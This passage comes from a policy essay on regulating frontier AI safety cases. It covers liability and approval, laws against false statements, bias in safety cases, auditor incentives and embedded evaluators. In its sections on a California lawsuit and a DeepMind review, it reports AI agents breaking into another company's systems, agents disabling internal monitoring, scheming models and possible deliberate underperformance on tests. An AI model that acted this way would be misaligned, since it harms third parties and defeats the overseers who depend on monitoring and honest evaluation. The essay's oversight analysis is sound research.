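| Small | Approval and withdrawal at the ideal standards, with partial liability to discourage excessive research |
| Large | Approval and withdrawal at lenient standards, without liability |

A government that can use only liability or only approval regulation should choose liability when the benefit to others is small and approval regulation when it is large. Henry and colleagues treat withdrawal as part of approval regulation in this comparison, so they don't rank it separately.

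They also consider harm that arrives as one event instead of gradually. Withdrawal then comes too late, because the first bad news is the disaster itself, so the choice is between approval and liability. Which of the two is better still depends on the benefit to others. Until a disaster happens, the absence of bad news makes everyone more confident that the model is safe, though perhaps not by much. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one would cause a disaster at a rate of 5% a year, two years without a disaster reduce the chance that it is dangerous only to 9.1%.

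Liability looks weaker for AI catastrophes than in this model, where the regulator can collect whatever it charges. If a disaster would cost far more than the company owns, the company has little reason to care about the part it can't pay, which strengthens the case for approval in advance. Withdrawal may also fail, even before any disaster, because a regulator can't get an AI model back once the developer has published it for download or thieves have copied it.

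Later review can still help with honesty. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose effects become clearer only after they begin, when undoing them is costly. They find that the case for later review is stronger if a company can signal what it privately knows. A developer that expects bad news has more to fear from later review, so a developer's willingness to release subject to one could be evidence that it doesn't expect bad news.

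Governments must also decide whether approval protects a company from later lawsuits. American courts have reached different answers for drugs and medical devices. Henry and colleagues favour such protection when a product greatly benefits others, but the companies in their model can't hide evidence. If approval protected an AI developer completely, *L* would be zero for any lie discovered afterwards. Drug regulation offers a possible compromise, since Henry and colleagues report that drug companies seldom face liability unless they withheld information, as happened with the painkiller Vioxx.

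### Laws against false safety statements

California and New York have passed laws specifically for frontier AI developers, and the European Union regulates general-purpose models through its AI Act. None of these laws requires a developer to get approval before an ordinary release, but all three provide penalties for false information.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act (general-purpose models) |
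|---|---|---|---|
| False information covered | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, or compliance with its own safety framework | False statements by large developers, who also face penalties for missing reports | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to official requests for information |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
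| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Fines possible since August 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. According to a legislative bill analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. They also exempted statements that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption protects developers that make honest, careful mistakes, which reduces the danger that the law will discourage candour.

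The fines in the two American laws are far smaller than what a developer could gain from a false statement. If the developer gains $500 million and keeps it, a $1 million fine can't deter the false statement even if detection is certain. If the developer also loses the $500 million, regulators would still need to detect 99.8% of false statements to deter them. A European company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. To deter false answers worth €500 million each, the Commission would need to detect 83% of them if the company kept its gains and 45% if it lost them.

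The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which takes away part of those gains. The rule against "incomplete" answers seems to cover a developer that reports its three good test runs and leaves out the other seven. The rule applies only to answers the Commission has requested, but a misleading safety assessment might also breach the developer's separate duty to assess and reduce serious risks.

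SB 53 also penalises large developers that break their own safety frameworks. The penalty makes their promises more credible but gives them a reason to promise less. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The law is unlikely to be the main cause, since Karnofsky was already pushing for changes before it passed.

In the largest American case so far, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack in which the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The reported claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition under older laws, not for a breach of SB 53. No court has ruled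 on them, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

California wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Losing those profits could deter a company far more than a $1 million fine. But the complaint also cites OpenAI's own disclosures, including its report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. Other developers might decide to publish less.

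Secrecy may not protect developers. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A state could preserve some of the incentive to be candid by penalising companies for withholding records but giving them credit for reporting problems promptly.

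State enforcement also faces political opposition. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* notes that President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. A developer that expects the federal government to stop state enforcement cases would expect a lower *p*, regardless of the statutes.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can expose a false safety case before anyone gets hurt, which makes them especially useful where harm is rare. Suppose 20 people know that a claim is false. If each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the probability of detection is 18%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 2%, the probability of detection rises to 33%, above the 20% needed in the original example. Colleagues who own shares in the same company probably don't act independently, so the real figures could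 be lower.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage serious safety risks for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. According to the California Legislature's analysis, lawmakers removed contractors from the protection before passing the bill. That is a serious gap, since outside contractors often carry out safety tests and may be the first to notice that a report has left out their results.

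The RAISE Act doesn't appear to have its own whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law protects workers, including many contractors, who report suspected lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act and also protects contractors.

Whistleblowers are most useful against false statements and hidden results, because someone at the company knows what happened. They help much less when a test was too easy or everyone chose to read an ambiguous result generously, because employees who sincerely believe the safety case have nothing to report.

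## Bias in safety cases written without intent to deceive

A team can write a misleading safety case and still believe it. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it, can cause this because a team that has to argue that a system is safe starts from that conclusion.

Suppose a developer asks its engineers to argue that a monitor will catch dangerous requests. The engineers test it on the attacks they had in mind when they built it. The monitor misses a few, and they attribute the misses to odd wording that real users would probably avoid. Once every claim has a test result beside it, the argument looks complete and they stop. A colleague watching them might not object to any single step.

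Small misreadings of evidence can add up to a large error. Suppose a team starts out 50% confident that its system is safe and collects five results that are equally likely whether the system is safe or not. Its confidence should stay at 50%, but if it reads each result as 1.5 times as likely for a safe system, its confidence rises to 88%. Stopping tests early also makes a team more likely to miss flaws. If a team has a 20% chance per week of finding a serious flaw, it will miss the flaw 51% of the time if it stops after three weeks and 11% of the time if it stops after ten.

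### Why stricter rules may not help

In the threshold model, the expected loss from getting caught helps deter developers from overstating. Sincere authors don't think they are overstating, so a larger fine for lying has no effect on them.

A penalty for being wrong, whatever the motive, gives biased authors some reason to look harder for mistakes. But they underestimate their chance of being wrong, so they respond too weakly. If a developer would lose $500 million if its safety case were wrong, and the chance of that is 10%, removing the risk is worth $50 million. Authors who put the chance at 1% would spend at most $5 million. California's law does a little better than a ban on lying alone, since it exempts a sincere statement only if it is also reasonable.

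Raising the threshold could even make the bias worse. The team in the example needs six neutral results to become 90% confident and 12 to become 99% confident, so a reviewer who asks for 99% gets a safety case twice as long about the same system. A very high bar also doesn't deter sincere authors the way it deters people who knowingly exaggerate. Higher stakes may give sincere authors more reason to hope for a good result, though nobody seems to have measured this among people who write safety cases.

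The kind of strictness matters because this team can explain away only weak evidence. A result that is 0.8 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one is weak evidence that the system is unsafe, but with the same bias the team reads it as weak evidence of safety. A result that is half as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one still lowers the team's confidence that the system is safe. A reviewer therefore limits the effect of bias more by demanding tests that an unsafe system would clearly fail than by demanding more confidence from the same tests.

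### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, had finished a safety case for the aircraft in March 2005. It took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to an extract from the official inquiry in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

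He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which led the people involved to treat the safety case as paperwork. Even if the fleet had gone those 30 years without a fire of this kind, that would show only that the chance of one was below about 10% a year, by the rule of thumb for trials without a failure. The aircraft were also getting older and flying more often, so their past record was a poor guide.

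Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, reported that the Nimrod safety case had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, and did not address the missing fire suppression. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not alarmed anyone. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base knew most about how the aircraft behaved, but they had no part in preparing the safety case, and very few even knew it existed.

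The task encouraged this. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the people writing the safety case had to show from old design documents that the aircraft was safe, rather than look for gaps in its safety. Haddon-Cave called such military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies. He also found that they were far too long, partly because consultants wanted to justify their invoices, and that auditors checked the process instead of the substance. Requiring more documentation would probably have made the safety case longer without correcting the omission.

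The Nimrod safety case isn't a pure example of innocent bias. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's summary, which refers to "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". Wishful thinking could explain why people didn't worry about the leaks, but not so easily why they accepted a safety case as finished with so many risks still open.

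### Leveson and her critics

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable if used properly. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson is much less optimistic. She advised the American commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people wanted the United States to adopt safety cases for offshore drilling. She examined the idea in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised her objections in a 2014 email to a mailing list for safety engineers.

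Leveson puts confirmation bias first on her list. She thinks it has made most published safety cases wrong, and that it affects reviewers as much as authors. She prefers rules that set the procedures companies must follow, arguing that a company bound by such rules can't choose what to show the regulator or leave out negative evidence.

That seems too strong. Somebody still has to judge how well a company carried out a required hazard analysis, and a fixed procedure may miss a danger its writers never imagined. One engineer on the same list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, replied that people can ignore bad test results under either system, and he called doing so plain dishonesty. This misses Leveson's point about people who don't notice what they are ignoring. The engineer's own experience is a better reply. He set out to argue for a piece of railway equipment after an accident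 inquiry, but the evidence convinced him that it increased the risk.

Peter Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, accepts that confirmation bias is a danger and says this is why British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases so rigorously. He helped to develop the British system, so he isn't a neutral judge. Rigorous challenge also depends on having enough regulators. By Leveson's count, Britain had about one offshore inspector per rig, while the United States had about 60 for 3,500 installations. An AI regulator with few experts would be closer to the American situation.

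The two also disagree about whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson points out that civil aviation has one of the best accident records without using them. Wilkinson replies that she gives no source for her claim that offshore oil, which uses them, has much higher accident rates. He cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. But the review covered perceived benefits, and both sides admit that major accidents are too rare, and have too many causes, to settle the question.

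Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who also defend safety cases, reject the claim that engineers only ever write them at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

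In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least a basic understanding of its own situation. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the review and could comment on a draft.

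They used Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to create. The reviewer splits a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, and searches each step for "defeaters", which are reasons the step might be wrong. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. For each piece of evidence, the reviewer asks how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The team in the opening example answered this question too favorably.

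Many of the gaps concerned what DeepMind was claiming:

| Subject | What the reviewers could not establish |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment or wrote it as research |
| Severe harm | How much harm counts as severe |
| System | Whether "the model" includes tools, long-term memory and guardrails |
| Internal deployment | Which teams would use the model, for what, and whether this extends to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees |
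| Duration | How long the case remains valid, and what would invalidate it |

The reviewers also questioned the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found only a short analogy in support and offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

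The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at losses of $1 billion. The reviewers had to supply that definition themselves. Both incidents were accidents, but a scheming model with the same access could presumably cause similar damage without much stealth.

DeepMind's main claim was very broad, but the reviewers took it to cover only severe harm from a misaligned model. They couldn't tell whether it also covered people misusing a scheming model, or harm from simple mistakes. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's own tests. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in actual use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

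DeepMind listed several defeaters itself. It said its case would hold in the near future despite them, but didn't estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

Barrett and colleagues say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind. They praise the company for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly and publishing its tests. They applied the standards of a deployment decision to what may have been a research paper. Their findings don't establish why the gaps arose. Confirmation bias is one possible cause, but so are lack of time, confidentiality and the absence of agreed standards for such documents.

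### A dispute among AI safety researchers

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing safety cases would harm researchers' judgement because it puts them in the position of arguing for safety. He expects this to be worse at a company that would go ahead even without a good safety case, since the company would still want the document to make it look good. He would rather companies publish a risk report, which gives the strongest evidence on both sides and need not state an overall level of risk.

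Greenblatt also presents the main objection to his proposal, which is that AI companies can hide bad evidence or avoid looking for it. In a risk report, the missing evidence may read as "no compelling evidence" of danger and seem to permit the company to proceed, when it would seem a reason to stop if the company had to show that its model is safe. Greenblatt agrees that companies should bear the burden of proof, but doubts that a poor safety case would provoke strong action. He expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones and to make employees less likely to look for evidence of risk.

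Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt has identified a problem with how AI researchers use safety cases. They note that safety engineers have long warned about "paper safety", documents that merely confirm what everyone already believes. They recommend building the safety case throughout development, which should reduce the pressure to reach a particular conclusion, because engineers who find a flaw early can change the design. But AI companies are often in a hurry and may not start writing until the model is nearly ready, so Greenblatt could still be right about the safety cases they will actually produce.

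In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic gives a more encouraging first-hand account. His team had earlier written detailed safety cases for imaginary future models. He says that working on a real deployment forced the team to establish which security measures and evidence it actually had, and that this usefully changed its focus. But a team can find this work useful and still be biased about the safety case's conclusion.

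### Recording reasons for doubt

The simplest remedy is to make authors write down how each claim could be false. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) has a safety case's author develop one level of the argument, look for challenges to it, decide how to answer them and do the necessary work before moving to the next level. An independent review follows, and the author updates the case as the system changes.

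In Hawkins's example of an insulin pump, the top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the first level below it covers the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. At that point someone might ask whether the list of hazards is complete, while the answer can still affect the design.

Writing down the doubts about each claim also makes it easier to see how uncertain a long argument is. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. An author who feels comfortable with every claim may never notice how uncertain the conclusion is.

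This approach is weak because the people who choose which doubts to record also believe in the system. DeepMind's list shows that authors can record important objections without resolving them. Hawkins illustrates his method with the pump but doesn't test whether teams that use the method find more flaws.

### A team that argues against release

A separate team could write the opposing case, as Clymer and colleagues propose. Squair (2014) similarly wrote on Leveson's mailing list that he would have more faith in an argument for why the system is unsafe. Barrett and colleagues wrote three "counter-cases" to DeepMind's safety case, challenging its reliance on tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model without evidence about the organisation that built it.

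Their review is probably the best evidence that an opposing team can find problems in an AI safety case. However, it had no comparison group of neutral reviewers, and nobody knows whether it changed a decision.

An opposing team has its own bias. Suppose it finds a serious-looking objection to 90% of unsafe systems and 60% of safe ones, and half of all systems are unsafe. Finding an objection then raises the probability that a system is unsafe from 50% to only 60%. If the team tries hard and finds nothing, the probability that the system is safe rises from 50% to 80%. The reviewer may therefore learn more when the team finds nothing than when it finds an objection.

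The rejection of "risk cases" by Britain's Ministry of Defence, which Feakins and colleagues raise as an objection, has little bearing on this remedy, because it doesn't show that anyone tried an opposing case and found it useless. Haddon-Cave used the term for a shorter, better safety case under a new name, which would replace the old kind. *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), by the UK's military aviation safety regulator (the MAA), says the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, at least in principle, and the change of name was one of the four it rejected.

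### A neutral estimate of risk

The risk reports Greenblatt proposes as an alternative to safety cases can also be one-sided, as Anthropic's reassuring August report suggests. Greenblatt expects there will still be pressure to play down concerns. He would ideally have outsiders with no financial conflict of interest work inside the company and write the report.

A developer can submit a neutral report and still bear the burden of proof. The reviewer could ask for an estimate of the risk with the evidence on both sides, and approve the system only if the report convincingly shows that the risk is below the threshold. Missing evidence would still count against the developer. The report's writers would not be told to argue for approval, although they would still know what result their employer wanted.

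There is very little evidence that any of these formats reduces bias. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli et al.) found very little research on whether safety case methods work.

Researchers could test the formats without waiting for accidents. They could give many teams the same test records for a system with flaws known only to the researchers, and randomly assign each team to write a safety case, an opposing case or a neutral estimate. They would then count the flaws each team found and its false alarms. They could also vary the approval threshold and pay some teams a bonus if a reviewer approved the system, to find out whether stricter approval or higher stakes make honest authors more biased.

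## Who reviews the safety case, who pays and what they can see

Opposing teams and neutral reports help only if the reviewer is willing to give an unfavourable review. A reviewer that the developer chooses and pays may be unwilling, because it could lose the developer as a client.

In the basic threshold model, each point of overstatement cost the developer $10 million, half of which was the expected loss from getting caught. If the developer can hire a careless reviewer who never checks the evidence behind the reported score, that half disappears. Each point then costs $5 million, and the falsification range widens from 10 points to 20. A worse reviewer would sign any safety case. The table shows how many more developers get approval with each of these reviewers than with a careful one, using the same bell-shaped spread as before.

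| Threshold | Extra approvals, careless reviewer | Extra approvals, reviewer who signs anything |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6% | 15.9% |
| 60 | 34.1% | 50.0% |
| 70 | 34.1% | 84.1% |
| 80 | 13.6% | 97.7% |

A careless reviewer is most useful to the developer at a threshold of about 65, because large exaggerations still take a lot of work, but a reviewer who signs anything becomes more useful as the threshold rises. If approval is worth $100 million and the developer has to pick its reviewer before it knows how safe its model will be, a reviewer who signs anything is worth $32 million to it at a threshold of 50 and $93 million at 70, including what it saves on exaggeration.

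The reviewer also risks its reputation by signing a false report. If that reputation is worth $300 million and the report has a 20% chance of being discovered as false, the reviewer would want at least $60 million to sign. The developer would pay that at an approval threshold of 70 but not at 50. A regulator that raises the threshold and lets developers choose their reviewers may therefore lead previously honest reviewers to sign false reports.

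### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

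In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these safeguards hadn't worked. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

To check the reports, Duflo and colleagues sent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. For particulates, a form of air pollution, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. At least seven in eight violators must therefore have received a clean report, so the auditors were clearing many more plants than those just over the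 limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

With the state regulator, Duflo and colleagues then ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants in and around the two largest cities. About half kept the old system. The others got a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
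3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% and the average understatement of pollution by nearly 70%. It did not end the cheating, since 39% of particulate readings still fell just under the limit, compared with only 14% in the repeat measurements.

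Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. Since the same firms reported differently under different incentives, the result can't be due to better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Water pollution fell clearly, but the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

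The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many of them stayed above the limit. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The limit did not change during the experiment, but honest reporting made it effective, at least against the worst offenders.

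The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they argue that each part depends on the others. For example, repeat measurements do little if auditors can still win clients with a reputation for leniency, and a higher fee does little if a plant can add a bribe.

The evidence about two of the parts is weaker because neither comparison was randomized. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, interrupting a downward trend. Auditors at plants in the old system also became more accurate after a surprise check on one of their clients. Both results suggest that checking the auditor's work matters, as well as changing who pays for it.

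### What carries over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could charge every developer a fee and pay reviewers from it, so that no reviewer's income depended on their verdict.

Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because there are only a handful of leading AI developers and few qualified reviewers. Even a draw among three organisations would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one or dismissing a strict one. But the reviewers would need to have no other business with the developer, which could leave very few to choose from. With so few developers to compare, researchers also couldn't measure the reform's effect as precisely.

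The largest difference from pollution audits is that no simple measurement shows whether an AI system is safe. A college can check an auditor's honesty by measuring the dust from the same boiler ten days later. A second reviewer can rerun an AI test, but a safety case also depends on judgements, such as whether the test resembles a real attack. Two honest reviewers may disagree about those judgements, so paying them for agreeing could teach each to guess what the other will say.

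Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which the person in charge changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could adapt this by planting known flaws in some of the test records or in a trial version of a model, then paying reviewers more for finding them. This would reveal which reviewers hardly look, but it would be a weaker test of their ability to find a danger that nobody had thought of planting.

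The plants in Gujarat also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. An AI developer that can release its model whatever the reviewer says has much less reason to make the model safer.

### Proposals for auditing frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for AI. Outside experts would use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and would examine the whole company as well as its models. They would look at who makes safety decisions, how the company protects its models from theft, and how its staff use unreleased models.

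To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

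Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can support. At level 1, which they consider the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's claims and assesses risks across the company. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

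Passing an audit in the next few years will therefore not rule out that the company misled the auditor. This is a strong reason to publish the audit's level along with the verdict. Otherwise a developer could obtain a level 1 audit and let customers assume that it proves more.

Several of the plan's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work from more auditing. This interest may make them optimistic about what private auditors can achieve, though it doesn't make the plan wrong.

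### When Anthropic has to accept a review

Anthropic's own policy requires much less than the plan, though the company has recently gone further than the policy requires. The table compares the plan with the policy and with the terms Anthropic has agreed with METR.

| Subject | Brundage and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Regular deep assessments, with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents | Compulsory only if a Risk Report covers models past the AI research threshold and its public version omits too much |
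| Choice of reviewer | Accredited auditors on standard terms | Anthropic chooses, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto the choice |
| Redaction | Auditors and companies may publish a redacted version | Anthropic may redact, and METR may say publicly that it disagrees |
| Full findings | Board, executives and in some cases regulators | No general duty to give them to a regulator |

The trigger leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion. Anthropic declared in November that it had met the research threshold, but it based this on the company's overall progress rather than on a particular model, so it isn't clear whether the next Risk Report will count as covering a model past the threshold.

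Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used its own power to request a review of the August report, and he thought it should at least do so next time.

METR has reviewed parts of two Risk Reports. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, as it explained when it released the original and updated reviews together (METR, 2026). An outside reviewer can evidently criticize Anthropic's work and get the company to change a document.

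Readers of the public version of the August report could miss how close the estimated speedup from AI was to a factor of two. That version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

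The exact number matters because Anthropic's research threshold depends on a doubling of progress. An estimate just under a threshold doesn't prove distortion, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the public sentence sounded more certain than the private one. METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Only a reviewer with both versions could have discovered this.

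### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners.

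By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic apparently gave up some of that control during the negotiations.

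The four pilots OpenAI announced in November are narrower. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe most of the terms in the table. Mother Jones isn't neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | General assessment of risk | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
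| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | OpenAI can withhold information and selects the staff it may speak to |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
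| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Finding faults in models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly what it could not examine. This is valuable because readers can tell a clean result from one with large gaps in what was examined.

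The blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but says that the pilots don't meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She points out that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages, and that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI answers that the field has no standards for such work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

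Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, but OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, a colleague who knows about a missing test result might now hesitate to mention it.

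Evaluators are funded in different ways. METR relies on donations and takes no fee, though it accepts free use of the models. Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, directly. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with an AI company should do this work.

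Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the people who run its joint business with Anthropic would hardly welcome a damaging report. A plant in Gujarat had no joint business with its auditor to give it this second source of influence.

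### Audit laws and the White House accord

Companies take on embedded evaluators voluntarily. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and it encourages AI companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI cites its pilots as support for its commitments under the accord. A company can apparently satisfy the accord's wording by choosing its own evaluator, negotiating the terms, and releasing its model before the evaluator has finished.

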